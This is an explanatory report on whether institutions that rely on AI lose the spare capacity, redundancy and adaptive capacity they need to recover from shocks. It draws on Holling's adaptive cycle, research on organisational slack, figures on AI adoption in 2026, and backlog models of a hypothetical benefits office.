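# Do institutions built around AI lose the spare capacity they need to recover from shocks?

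## What slack, redundancy and resilience mean

Many ecologists define resilience as the size of the disturbance a system can absorb while keeping its main functions. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling introduced the idea in 1973, and people who study firms, supply chains and governments have since borrowed it. Some researchers in this tradition argue that systems tend to lose resilience as they become more efficient and more tightly connected. Firms and public bodies are now handing work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often to save money, and the savings may come from cutting the spare capacity that used to get them through bad weeks. But AI can also add spare capacity, since software can take on extra work faster than an office can hire. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of shock and on several properties that people often group together as "robustness".

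### A benefits office

Imagine a public office that decides claims for housing support. It employs 100 caseworkers, each of whom can decide 10 claims a day, and 850 claims arrive on a normal day. The office can decide 1,000, so it has slack of 150 claims a day. Slack means capacity beyond what normal work needs, whether staff time, stock, money or computing power. The office then buys an AI system that decides 750 of the daily claims. It keeps 15 caseworkers for the other 100 claims, which are unusual. The supplier's computers could handle 3,000 claims a day.

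By the ordinary measure, the office has gained slack. Suppose a recession doubles the claims to 1,700 a day, in the same mix. The old office would have fallen behind by 700 claims a day. The new one falls behind by only 50, because the AI system handles its 1,500 and the caseworkers can decide 150 of the 200 unusual claims. Surge capacity, how far an institution can raise output above normal when demand jumps, has risen a great deal. Now suppose that claims stay normal and the AI system goes down. Fifteen people can decide 150 of the 850 claims, so the office falls behind by 700 a day, as the old office did in the recession. Its fallback capacity, the share of the work it can still do without its AI systems, is about 18%. So anyone who claims that AI has cut or raised an institution's slack has to say which disturbance they mean.

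Redundancy, unlike slack, means having more than one way to perform the same function, so that the function continues if one of them fails. An AI system with room for 3,000 claims has plenty of slack but no redundancy, because a single outage removes all of that room. Caseworkers who still know how to decide an ordinary claim by hand provide redundancy, though not much slack. A second AI system could provide both, unless its supplier builds on the same underlying model as the first, in which case one flaw can stop both systems (engineers call this common-cause failure).

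Diversity protects against that, because alternatives that work differently tend to fail under different conditions. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, describes 35 bird species that eat the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that kills fir trees in eastern Canada. Some species hunt modestly whether prey is scarce or plentiful, while others hunt hard within a narrow range of prey numbers. Together they keep fairly steady pressure on the budworm as individual species come and go. Human teams can lack diversity without noticing. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, warn that a team may look well coordinated and still be fragile because every difficult case ends up with the same specialist.

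The remaining terms describe what happens after the shock. The office's purpose is to pay people before the legal deadline, and its resilience is the largest outage, surge or run of errors it can take while still doing so. Return time is how long it takes to get back to normal. After a two-day outage, about 1,400 ordinary claims are waiting, and the new office's restored AI system clears them within a day. The old office could make only 150 extra decisions a day, so it would have needed more than nine days to clear the same backlog. Adaptive capacity is the ability to find and adopt a new way of working when the old one stops working. If the legislature rewrites the eligibility rules, somebody has to work out what a correct decision now looks like, and having idle computers or caseworkers doesn't guarantee that anybody can.

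### Speed of return and size of shock

The new office can clear the backlog from a two-day outage faster than the old one could, but it might not survive its supplier's bankruptcy. Holling (1973) drew this kind of distinction in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, using "stability" for the ability to return quickly to equilibrium and "resilience" for the ability to absorb change and persist. By 1996 these were called "engineering resilience" and "ecological resilience". This report calls the first "return time" and uses "resilience" only for the second.

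A one-line model makes the independence of the two exact. Let *x* be a system's distance from normal, and let it change at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*(1 − *x*/*a*).

A small disturbance shrinks at a rate of about *k*, so the typical return time is 1/*k*. A disturbance larger than *a* grows, and the system never recovers on its own. *k* and *a* can vary independently. A system with *k* = 1 per day and *a* = 10 recovers from a small disturbance in about a day but cannot recover from one larger than 10. A system with *k* = 0.1 per day and *a* = 100 takes about ten days but can withstand a shock ten times as large. An inspector who timed recoveries from small disturbances would wrongly rank the first system as better able to survive large shocks.

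Holling's clearest real example is the semi-arid grassland of east and south Africa. Wild herds used to graze it in short, intense bursts. Productive grasses that suffer in drought spread between bursts, and deep-rooted grasses that tolerate drought recovered during them, so the land kept both. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle, which gave the productive grasses a permanent advantage. Output rose and varied less, which a rancher would naturally see as improvement. But the change also crowded out the plants that held soil and water, so a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now let woody shrubs take over.

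The budworm forest has had six outbreaks since the early 1700s, which destroyed much of its mature fir. It does badly by any measure of steadiness, yet it has persisted. Holling argues that the outbreaks are part of the reason, because they keep fir from crowding out spruce and birch. Lake Michigan's trout fishery looked far healthier, yielding around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. It then collapsed almost to nothing by the 1950s, after a parasitic fish, the sea lamprey, arrived. Holling thinks heavy fishing had worn down the trout's resilience over decades in which nobody saw obvious signs of trouble.

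These are selected cases, and Holling conceded in 1973 that the sample was "inevitably biased". They show that quick recovery and large tolerance don't always occur together, but not how often one occurs without the other. There is no reason to assume that the frequency is the same in offices as in lakes.

### Waste or insurance?

Research on firms uses "slack" to mean more than spare capacity. Richard Cyert and James March popularised the term in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which treats a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who each need a reason to stay. They define slack as the gap between the firm's total resources and the payments it must make to hold the coalition together. It includes higher wages than necessary, generous dividends and executive perks. *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?* (Sigerstad, 2004) quotes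 their account of its two functions. In good years slack absorbs surplus and keeps everyone's expectations from rising too fast, and in bad years it provides "a pool of emergency resources". Some of those resources are only money. Cutting a dividend in a crisis frees funds, but does not in itself provide the capacity to decide housing claims.

Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether slack is worth its cost. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, describes two views. Agency theorists, who study conflicts of interest between owners and managers, consider slack wasteful because managers spend it on nice offices and unrelated acquisitions, and shareholders struggle to restrain them. Behavioural theorists see it as a cushion against shocks and a source of money for experiments that a tight budget would rule out. But Suzuki adds that a firm with plenty of slack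 can hit its targets without fixing anything, so it searches less hard for the causes of its problems.

The evidence leans towards seeing slack as insurance, up to a point. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004), a meta-analysis of 66 studies, found that firms with more slack tended to have better financial results, for each of the three kinds of slack it examined. This is only a correlation, and profitable firms can build up reserves more easily. *Saving for the bad times* (2020) is more relevant to shocks because it follows more than 400 Spanish industrial firms through the 2008 crisis and into the recovery. It found every kind of slack useful in the downturn. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) studied 264 departments of two multinationals and proposed an inverted-U relationship between slack and innovation, because too little slack stops people experimenting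 and too much weakens discipline over the experiments. An institution with too much slack could therefore benefit from losing some of it to AI.

Most of this research uses financial measures, which are a poor guide to the spare capacity the benefits office needs. Suzuki separates "unabsorbed" slack such as cash, which managers can redirect at once, from "absorbed" slack such as excess stock, machines and support staff, which is already built into the organisation. During an outage, the office needs people who can decide claims that same morning. Hiring and training caseworkers takes months, even when there is cash to pay for it.

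Slack can also move from one organisation to another. Sigerstad found that stocks of parts fell at American car manufacturers while they rose at the suppliers, and suggests that the manufacturers kept control of the reserve without owning it. The benefits office has done something similar, since its spare computing power belongs to the AI supplier. That works well if only this office needs the extra power. But the supplier may be relying on the same machines to cover dozens of other offices, and in a recession they would all need them in the same month.

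### The argument under test

With the terms in place, the argument runs in four premises:

1. Efficient, tightly connected systems lose resilience.
2. AI makes institutions more efficient and more connected in the way that matters for this loss.
3. The loss is hard to reverse.
4. It therefore strengthens the case for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over economy, culture and state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

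Connectedness here means how strongly the parts of a system control and depend on one another. A brittle system works well in normal conditions but is likely to fail badly under an unusual disturbance. Holling's adaptive cycle, a four-phase pattern of growth, conservation, release and reorganisation, offers a reason why systems might gradually become brittle. But Holling also supplied the best counterexample. Birds and mammals hold their body temperature within a narrow band, close to the level that would kill them. They flourish even though they can survive internal temperatures across a range of only about 20 degrees centigrade, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded land animals. Holling credits five overlapping mechanisms of temperature control, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat, none of them especially efficient. Tight control seems to be survivable when several different mechanisms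 share the work, which suggests that redundancy and diversity matter more than efficiency as such.

For the same reason, a productivity gain from AI does not show whether an institution has become brittle. If the benefits office had kept its 100 caseworkers, kept their skills current and used AI to clear their paperwork, it would have become more efficient without losing resilience. An institution loses resilience when it cuts staff, lets their skills lapse or routes more and more of its work through one supplier.

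Ecologists use the term hysteresis for a change that remains after its cause has gone. Holling cites a 17-year grazing experiment in the western United States in which removing the cattle did not bring the grass back once trees had grown dense enough to take most of the moisture. Most of the full recoveries that Holling knew of happened in open systems, where species could reinvade from outside. Similarly, an office that wants to return to human caseworkers after buying an AI system can hire them from the next town, but only if employers there still have some.

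The step to disempowerment is the largest inference of the four. If an institution cannot run without AI, the people in charge have less power to refuse what the AI does. But a brittle institution may also break down, which can put people back in charge.

### How far institutions depend on AI in late 2026

About a quarter of US businesses used AI by December 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The rise has been gradual. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and TechInformed, reporting on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Comparisons with earlier years are risky because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether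 firms used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Estimates of AI use also depend on what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use it more. Surveys of individuals give still higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of people who used generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16% used it daily. Financial effects are less common. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating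 profit, no more than before.

Almost none of this measures whether an institution has organised itself around AI. Gallup's 53% includes people who ask a chatbot to polish a letter twice a year and could lose the tool tomorrow without trouble. Surveys can also miss dependence. In the benefits office, software passes most claims straight to the AI system, so a survey of the 15 remaining caseworkers might find few daily users even though the office would stop without it. McKinsey's profit figure has the same weakness, since an institution can save nothing and still be unable to go back to working without AI. Liu and colleagues argue that productivity gains show successful use of a tool, while claims about resilience need direct measures, and they recommend that organisations rehearse important work with the AI system unavailable. For the benefits office, a direct measure of its resilience would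 be the number of claims it decided on the last day that the system was down.

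## Why growing systems may turn brittle, and what a rigidity trap is

The idea that efficient, tightly connected systems lose resilience comes largely from Holling's adaptive cycle, in which a forest, a company or a state grows, settles, breaks down and starts again. It is most vulnerable late in the settled period, when it looks most successful. Holling also described systems caught in a rigidity trap, which fail to break down and stay rich and tightly controlled for generations while serving most of their members badly. An AI-dependent state could become brittle or fall into a rigidity trap, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

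### The four phases

Holling (2001), in *Understanding the Complexity of Economic, Ecological, and Social Systems*, follows three properties through the cycle: potential, connectedness and resilience. Potential is the accumulated wealth that a system could put to new uses, such as nutrients and biomass in a forest, or skills and mutual trust in a society.

In a forest, the cycle begins on open ground after a fire. During the growth phase, pioneer plants spread quickly and depend little on one another, so losing a patch of them does not matter much. Over the following decades, slower, more competitive trees take over. They lock up nutrients that any seedling could once have used, their crowns meet overhead, and dead wood gathers beneath them. In this conservation phase, the forest holds far more biomass and changes little from year to year, but a fire can also travel much further through it.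 When a fire, storm or insect outbreak comes, it releases within days or months what took a century to build up. During the reorganisation that follows, the soil captures some of the freed nutrients, seeds arrive or sprout, and chance has more influence than at any other time over what grows next.

Holling (2004), in *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds*, calls the slow, fairly predictable phases of growth and conservation the "forward loop", and the fast, unpredictable phases of release and reorganisation the "back loop". Because established species, ideas or practices hold the resources during the forward loop, new ones can build up without having much effect until the back loop gives them an opening.

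Each of the three properties can be high or low, which makes eight combinations. The cycle passes through four of them, and Holling describes two more as traps.

| State | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Low | Low | High |
| Conservation | High | High | Low |
| Release | Low | High | Low |
| Reorganisation | High | Low | High |
| Poverty trap | Low | Low | Low |
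| Rigidity trap | High | High | High |

The conservation phase and the rigidity trap differ only in resilience. An observer therefore can't tell which one a wealthy, tightly controlled institution is in without finding out how large a shock it would survive.

One reason resilience may fall as a system matures is that a disturbance can cascade from part to part when the parts are highly connected (Sundstrom and Allen, 2019, *The adaptive cycle*). Another is that a system with more structure and more connections needs more resources just to maintain them, so its growth slows and it becomes less flexible (Walker, Gunderson and colleagues, 2006, *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience*).

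The benefits office could suffer from both problems. Contagion would occur if a faulty update made the AI system misjudge all 750 of its daily claims, and upkeep would become a problem if the supplier's contract used up the money that once paid for trying out other methods. Efficiency alone wouldn't cause either problem, though. Using separate systems for different kinds of claim would limit the damage from a faulty update, and a cheap contract would leave more money for trials than the old payroll did.

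### Companies, institutes and the Soviet Union

Sundstrom and Allen see the same pattern in business. Many young companies compete for a niche, a few grow huge and dominate it, sometimes for decades, and then they fail. But Sundstrom and Allen also note that surviving species can recover and compete again after a forest fire, whereas a failed company usually doesn't return. Start-ups and smaller rivals take over its market, and the economy renews itself this way. A tax authority or a court system has no rivals to replace it, so the business example is a poor guide to how a state would recover.

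Holling's examples of organisations are one insider's recollections of places where he worked. The Institute of Resource Ecology at the University of British Columbia and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria both began as places to develop new ideas, made large advances, and then became less responsive to new opportunities. The first closed despite its successes. The second changed only "grudgingly and partially", in Holling's words, and had to shrink. What people had learned there later flourished elsewhere.

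Holling's 2004 paper also applies the cycle to world politics. He argues that the decades after the Second World War were a forward loop in which wealth grew and became concentrated, and its owners built more connections to protect it, leaving little time or money for alternatives. He thinks the back loop began with the fall of the Berlin Wall and the collapse of communism. The Soviet Union looks like a late conservation phase, since central planning is tight connectedness almost by definition. But Holling wrote this more than a decade after the collapse, and it is easy to assign phases to a state when the date of its fall is already known.

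### How collapse moves up and renewal comes down

In a forest, needles turn over in a few years, trees in decades or centuries, and the whole forest more slowly. Holling and the ecologist Lance Gunderson called such a nested set of adaptive cycles a "panarchy". Two kinds of influence between its levels matter most.

In "revolt", a collapse at a small, fast level sets off one at a larger, slower level. For example, a ground fire climbs into the crown of one tree, then spreads to a patch of trees and then to the whole stand. According to Walker and colleagues, this can happen if the small cycles are synchronised, so that they all become vulnerable at once, or if they are so tightly linked that one collapse triggers the next. Fire and pests can spread across a landscape when its patches of trees are the same age, while a mixture of ages stops them.

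In "remember", a larger, slower level supplies what a smaller, faster one needs to renew itself. A burnt patch of forest regrows from the seed bank and the forest around it. Organisations and institutions hold the equivalent memory in societies.

In *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems*, Abel, Cumming and Anderies (2006) describe two cases from southern Zimbabwe that show how much this outside supply can matter. Commercial ranchers there had raised cattle since about 1912, at first with state subsidies. Those subsidies ended after independence in 1980, and the drought of 1991–1992 forced ranchers to sell animals into a falling market. They couldn't afford to restock with cattle, so many turned to wildlife and tourism. A 1975 law had already given landowners control over wildlife, and some ranchers had been experimenting with wildlife since the 1960s. Subsidies and new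 investors helped pay for fences, elephants and rhinoceros. Some ranches joined to form conservancies of up to 3,500 square kilometres.

Nearby, 300 families from crowded communal lands settled after 2001 on two ranches covering 470 square kilometres. The government failed to deliver the fencing, water and cattle dips it had planned. Drought came in 2002, livestock starved or caught diseases from wildlife, and poachers killed much of the remaining game. The settlers said they were worse off than before. Both groups went through a drought, but only the ranchers had working institutions and outside money. Abel and colleagues warn that too much outside support can weaken a community's capacity to organise itself, so they favour withdrawing it once that capacity reappears.

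In a panarchy, many small collapses can also help avoid large ones. Sundstrom and Allen suggest that regular fires in small patches keep fuel from building up across a whole forest. Holling argues that democracies have similarly replaced large collapses with small renewals by holding elections, at least while citizens are literate and paying attention. Walker and colleagues call an election a "programmed instability". It breaks the hold of those in power and lets new people in, without destroying any resources.

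This is one of the theory's more useful ideas for thinking about AI, because an election can renew only what the winners can change. Suppose a new government promises to reform housing support, then finds that nobody in the ministry can alter the AI system that decides claims. The AI system is part of the slower level in this example, and it would go on deciding claims as before even though voters had replaced the minister.

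### Exceptions

Holling did not think that every system goes through the cycle. For human institutions, the most important exception comes from foresight. If traders expect a metal to run short, they buy it now and the price rises. People then start to economise years before the mines are empty, so the bust is gradual rather than sudden.

Foresight has limits even in simple models. In *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) simulated a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Phosphorus builds up slowly in the sediment until a single large inflow sets off an outbreak of heavy pollution. In one version, a manager tries to control the problem through markets and can't prevent the outbreaks. In another, a governing board can influence them somewhat. The market manager fails because the build-up is so slow that the lake can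 look much the same the year before an outbreak as it did ten years earlier. Staff skills in an office that relies on AI might decline just as gradually and unnoticed. But an office can check for the decline, for example by switching the system off for a day and counting the claims staff process.

Walker and colleagues list further exceptions. A bog can turn into a forest as material slowly accumulates, without any collapse in between. A hurricane can flatten a young forest that is still highly resilient by any normal standard and has not gone through a brittle phase. And some societies stay between growth and conservation for a long time, in a "persistent phase", by spending resources on buffers and adaptation. A sensible government would presumably aim for this phase with AI by spending part of the growth in output on maintaining alternatives.

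### Two meanings of "rigidity trap"

A system in what Holling calls a rigidity trap has great wealth, tight control and high resilience. Its controls suppress new ideas or drive out the people who have them. Because it can absorb large shocks, it persists long after it has stopped adapting, which Holling regards as a perverse kind of resilience. Walker and colleagues similarly count harsh dictatorships among systems that are "very resilient" but undesirable.

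*Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (Carpenter and Brock, 2008) uses "rigidity trap" for a less durable condition, in which strong, self-reinforcing controls prevent the flexibility needed for adaptation. It presents one of the few formal models of adaptive capacity, in which too much control erodes that capacity, which raises the risk of catastrophic breakdown. The model also has a poverty trap at the other extreme, where connections are too loose for anyone to bring ideas and resources together to solve a problem. Shocks can help there by producing pulses of adaptive capacity, and a pulse may take hold and pull the system out of the trap.

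In the Carpenter and Brock model, more control harms a rigid system and helps a disorganised one. A poor country whose land registry, tax office and clinics keep separate paper files might become more adaptable if AI connected them. The same software could make a ministry less adaptable if every decision there already goes through one office.

*Navigating the adaptive cycle* (Fath, Dean and Katzmair, 2015) takes a view closer to Carpenter and Brock's. It describes a rigid system as one that has refined its processes so far that little room remains for innovation. A few key members hold most of the influence, diversity is low, and the system is "brittle and vulnerable to disturbance". Its managers often respond to trouble by propping up the existing order, even using up the resources that a recovery would need. This delays the collapse and can make it worse. Fath and colleagues recommend keeping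 diversity and buffers, and allowing small disturbances, as ways out of the trap.

Archaeologists Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues (2008) looked for this pattern in *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest*. They compared the Mimbres, Mesa Verde and Hohokam societies and found that greater rigidity went with harsher transformation. Three cases are very few, and because all three societies eventually transformed, the sample included no rigid society that carried on without transforming.

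The disagreement is probably about terminology. When Holling lists his three properties, he treats resilience and adaptive capacity as the same thing. But his rigidity trap makes sense only if they are different, because a system in the trap has high resilience and little adaptive capacity. Carpenter and Brock model the loss of adaptive capacity and conclude that breakdown becomes more likely. Holling describes a system that has also lost adaptive capacity but has other means of surviving shocks, such as money, coercion or control over information. Both situations are possible, and which one applies to a real institution depends on whether it has those other means.

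### Telling the diagnoses apart

People who warn that AI is making a state rigid could mean that the state is brittle, like a forest in the late conservation phase, that it is in a trap that will end in breakdown, or that it is in a trap that will persist. Simple arithmetic shows how these three conditions differ.

Suppose a state can absorb 10 units of trouble before it stops working, and that an ordinary bad year brings 4.

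- **Brittle:** The state cuts its reserves, and its tolerance falls by half a unit a year. After 13 years it can absorb only 3.5, and the next ordinary bad year breaks it.
- **A trap that ends in breakdown:** The state's tolerance stays at 10, but its rules fit the world less and less well and nobody can change them. Uncorrected faults add half a unit of trouble a year. After 13 years they amount to 6.5, and an ordinary bad year brings the total to 10.5.
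- **A trap that persists:** Faults pile up at the same rate, but they fall on people who have no way to make trouble for the state. The state still faces only 4 units in a bad year and can absorb 10, so it carries on.

The first two states fail in the same year and would look alike to anyone watching only their outages, but they need different remedies. Rebuilding reserves cures the brittle state. In the trap that ends in breakdown, 2 extra units of reserves delay the breakdown by only four years, because the faults keep growing. In the trap that persists, extra reserves make the state safer but don't help the people who bear its mistakes.

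To tell brittleness from a rigidity trap in an AI-dependent state, an investigator would need two records kept over several years. One would show the largest outage, surge or run of errors that public services get through. The other would show whether known faults are fixed and how long that takes, for example after auditors find that the system wrongly rejects claims from people with two jobs.

| Diagnosis | Largest shock survived | Known faults | After a severe shock |
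|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | Shrinks as reserves fall | Officials still correct them | Services break down, and officials can try something new |
| Trap that ends in breakdown | Shrinks as faults pile up | Remain and grow | Services break down, with few alternatives ready |
| Trap that persists | Stays large | Remain and grow | The same arrangement returns |

An investigator can use the record of faults to tell the brittle state from both traps. To tell the traps apart, the investigator has to see whether faults that officials leave alone later hurt the state through lost revenue, mass appeals, strikes or lost elections. The trap is building towards a breakdown if they do, and may last if the state can ignore them.

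AI could push a state in any of these directions. An office that uses AI to find patterns in appeals may detect and correct its faults sooner, which works against both traps, but one that uses AI to replace the staff who understood the rules may lose the ability to correct anything. A government that uses AI to handle every surge in demand, keep services running and watch for protest could gain much more tolerance while it stops listening to citizens. It would then move from a trap that ends in breakdown to one that persists. More spare capacity in that government would be bad for citizens, because a bad institution would no longer face the pressure of a collapse.

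### Caste and the Soviet Union

Holling's example of a trap that persists is the rigid caste system. Caste ranking in India survived the Mughal conquest, British rule and the 1950 constitution's ban on caste discrimination, and it still affects whom many people marry and what work they do. It mostly harmed people at the bottom, who for centuries had little power to disturb those above them. Both the system's survival and the weakness of the people it harmed fit the third diagnosis. The example is weakest in calling the system rigid, because historians dispute how fixed caste was before British officials recorded it in censuses and used it in administration. If groups could gradually raise their standing in earlier centuries, the system was adapting, and some of its endurance came from flexibility.

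The Soviet Union is harder to classify. It survived the German invasion of 1941, in which more than 20 million of its people died, so it could once tolerate enormous shocks. In the 1970s it was still a superpower with full control over its press and factories, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that it was in a lasting rigidity trap. By the end of 1991 it no longer existed. Holling mentions it in the same passage as the caste system, warning that such systems may contain the seeds of their own destruction. This warning comes close to merging his definition with the one Carpenter and Brock later used.

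The Soviet Union's end partly supports both readings. Faults had built up over decades, including poor harvests, dependence on oil exports and factories that made goods nobody wanted, which supports the reading that the trap ends in breakdown. But the end came after Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened the controls, and without an invasion or a famine. North Korea kept its controls and survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Perhaps the Soviet trap would also have persisted if Soviet leaders had been willing to use more force and had found a richer country to support them.

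If that is right, the two traps differ partly in what rulers do and who helps them, so nobody can tell them apart from the structure of the system alone. A diagnosis of an AI-dependent state would have the same limits. It could establish whether officials still correct known faults and whether those faults are making bad years worse, but not how long a determined government would hold on.

### How good is the evidence for the cycle?

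The adaptive cycle has been popular for decades, but few people have tested it. Sundstrom and Allen, who defend it, concede that researchers in many fields adopted it "despite the lack of empirical evidence", apart from a couple of studies. *The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024), a review of 112 studies of natural resources, found that researchers had mostly applied the theory haphazardly, using it as a framework for telling a story and rarely as a set of hypotheses that could turn out false. Without an agreed procedure to prevent it, they could bend data to fit the expected path. The review warns that this can lead to poor advice for managers, and proposes a seven-step procedure for testing the theory.

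Abel and colleagues compared the theory with four histories: the two from Zimbabwe, an Aboriginal hunter-gatherer society in New South Wales that collapsed under colonisation and partly recovered, and a sheep-farming system there that survived drought. In general, the cases did not pass through the phases in order, and resilience did not decline before the release. The second finding matters most here, because the argument that AI is making successful institutions brittle has to assume that resilience declines before collapse. The cases fit other parts of the theory better. Slow changes mostly controlled resilience, as Holling had proposed, and outside resources were often key to recovery. Four cases can't refute a theory about complex systems in general, and Abel and colleagues admit that they relied on judgement and intuition as well as data.

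Their paper also shows that researchers use the theory inconsistently. In its introduction, resilience rises through growth and conservation and peaks at the release, but according to its abstract, the theory implies that resilience declines before the release. In Holling's version, it declines. Fath and colleagues redefine resilience as the ability to get through all four phases, so a system can collapse and still count as resilient. If people who use the cycle can't agree on whether resilience, its central variable, rises or falls before the release, a good match between the theory and a case history is weak evidence.

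A statistical test arrived in 2015. Angeler, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Cycle*, used records of phytoplankton, the tiny drifting organisms that bloom in the Baltic Sea every spring and summer. They had samples from one coastal and one offshore station, taken about every two weeks from 1994 to 2011. They treated each bloom as an adaptive cycle. In spring, fast-growing diatoms multiply first, slower dinoflagellates replace them, and the bloom collapses as nutrients run out. The researchers made three predictions:

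- **Reorganisation:** Spring and summer blooms contain different communities of species.
- **Conservatism:** Each bloom follows much the same course from year to year.
- **Adaptation:** The species in the blooms change over the long term, and do so differently in spring and summer.

They tested the three predictions with a method that compares whole communities at once, as analysis of variance compares averages. Spring and summer communities differed strongly (*F* = 31.2, *P* = 0.0001), and the difference changed over the years (*F* = 5.7, *P* = 0.001), as the adaptation prediction required. For conservatism, the researchers expected no significant interaction between the type of bloom and the months within it, and found none (*F* = 1.1, *P* = 0.223). They concluded that the data supported all three predictions.

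The result for conservatism is much weaker than the other two, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, particularly with only three monthly values per bloom. When the researchers plotted how the communities changed, spring blooms traced similar U-shaped paths, but some summer blooms zigzagged. More importantly, they did not measure connectedness or resilience, so they could not tell whether either changed before a bloom collapsed. Sunlight and temperature also determine much of the timing in the Baltic, and ecologists already had a good theory of plankton succession that predicts the turnover of species. The study shows that one part of the adaptive cycle can be put into a testable form, but it did not test the claim about brittleness.

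Sundstrom and Allen think better measurement will vindicate the theory. They argue that the cycle arises from how complex systems organise themselves, so it should be everywhere. They cite computer models in support, including a simulated ecosystem by Jain and Krishna in which changing patterns of connection drove both growth and collapse. They say past studies may have missed the cycle by measuring only whole systems, since a forest can be stable overall while patches within it collapse and regrow. They propose identifying the scales at which a system operates and following a few indicators at each one.

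This is a reasonable programme, but the defence has a gap. Sundstrom and Allen say that the cycle is ubiquitous and that movement through its phases "is not rigid or predetermined", and those claims together are compatible with almost any history. Their more specific prediction is better because it could be tested and found false. They expect disturbances to follow a power law, in which small events are common and very large ones rare, and they expect this pattern to be absent during collapse and to strengthen steadily through growth and conservation.

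Others have started to compute the phases directly. zu Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*, developed a general method for estimating where a system is in the cycle, and applied it to simulated genotypes and European economies, among other cases. According to *Novelty, variability, and resilience* (2025), the method measures connectedness by an index of a network's growth and organisation, and potential by the theoretical maximum of that index. The 2025 study uses similar indices for a marine ecosystem. This is an advance on fitting the cycle to a historical narrative. But an index that assigns every system to a phase will find phases whether or not the systems follow the cycle. To test the theory, researchers would have to classify a few hundred firms or economies in advance, then see whether those in "late conservation" broke down more often than the rest.

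These ideas also may not carry over from ecosystems to societies. Walker and colleagues were unsure after comparing 15 regional case studies. They knew of many ecosystems with distinct alternative states and thresholds between them, but few clear examples in societies. People can see a threshold coming and avoid it, or cross it on purpose. Walker and colleagues called their ideas "propositions" rather than hypotheses because they were still loosely defined and hadn't been rigorously tested.

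On this evidence, the adaptive cycle suggests hypotheses but cannot predict whether or when a bank will fail because it has grown efficient and connected its departments through AI. It does give good reasons to check whether reserves are shrinking unnoticed, whether small failures still happen and lead to changes, and whether anyone outside the institution could help rebuild it. The premise that efficient, tightly connected systems lose resilience is therefore too strong as a general law, though it may hold for particular institutions. Finding out requires tracing which connections would spread a failure through an institution and which would bring help.

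## How spare capacity and connections affect recovery

How quickly an institution recovers depends on how much capacity it has beyond its normal load, and on whether its connections bring help or spread problems. Simple models can quantify both effects and show how a connection that helps an institution survive a small crisis can cause it to fail in a large one.

### A backlog model

Suppose a smaller benefits office with no AI receives 80 claims a day, and its ten caseworkers can decide 100. A flood closes it for five days, and 400 claims pile up. After it reopens, new claims take up 80 of its 100 daily decisions, which leaves 20 for the backlog, so it needs 20 days to catch up.

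If the office normally received 95 claims a day, the flood would leave 475 claims and only 5 spare decisions a day to clear them. Catching up would take 95 days. The workload is less than a fifth higher, but the return time is almost five times as long. For an office that normally uses a share *u* of its capacity and closes for *D* days,

return time = *D* × *u*/(1 − *u*).

The fraction is 4 when the office uses 80% of its capacity, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Cutting the last of the spare capacity therefore does far more harm than cutting the first, and a manager who has cut staff twice without trouble may not expect the harm a third cut causes.

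Now the office that receives 80 claims a day adopts an AI system. Its capacity rises to 200 claims a day, but it keeps only one caseworker, who can decide 10 a day without the system.

| Disturbance | Office without AI | Office with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office closes for 5 days | 400 claims waiting, 20 days to clear | 400 claims waiting, about 3 days to clear |
| Demand doubles for 5 days | 300 claims waiting, 15 days to clear | No backlog |
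| AI system stops for 5 days | No effect | 350 claims waiting, about 3 days to clear |
| AI system stops for 60 days | No effect | 4,200 claims waiting, 35 days to clear once it returns |

As in the larger office, the AI system provides spare capacity during shocks that leave it running, but makes the office vulnerable to shocks that stop it. After a short outage, the office needs only three days to catch up. The danger comes from long outages. If the supplier never restores the system, the backlog grows by 70 claims a day until the office finds another way to work.

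The model leaves out the office's legal deadline, which is a serious omission. Suppose the law allows 30 days for a decision and the caseworker takes the oldest claims first. During an AI outage, eight claims arrive for every one decided, so the age of the oldest claim grows by seven-eighths of a day each day, and the office would start missing the deadline after about 34 days. Spare AI capacity would shorten the return time by clearing the backlog faster after the outage, but it wouldn't postpone the first missed deadline. Fallback capacity would make the office more resilient to losing its AI. With enough caseworkers to decide 40 claims a day, it could run for 60 days before missing the deadline.

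Backlogs also create work, because claimants phone, complain and apply again while they wait. Suppose that every 100 waiting claims add as much work each day as one new claim. The office without AI has 20 spare decisions a day, so a backlog above 2,000 would keep growing even after the office reopened. The office with AI has 120 spare decisions a day and could recover from any backlog below 12,000. In this case, spare AI capacity lets the office recover from larger backlogs as well as clear them faster, as long as the AI system can do the extra work.

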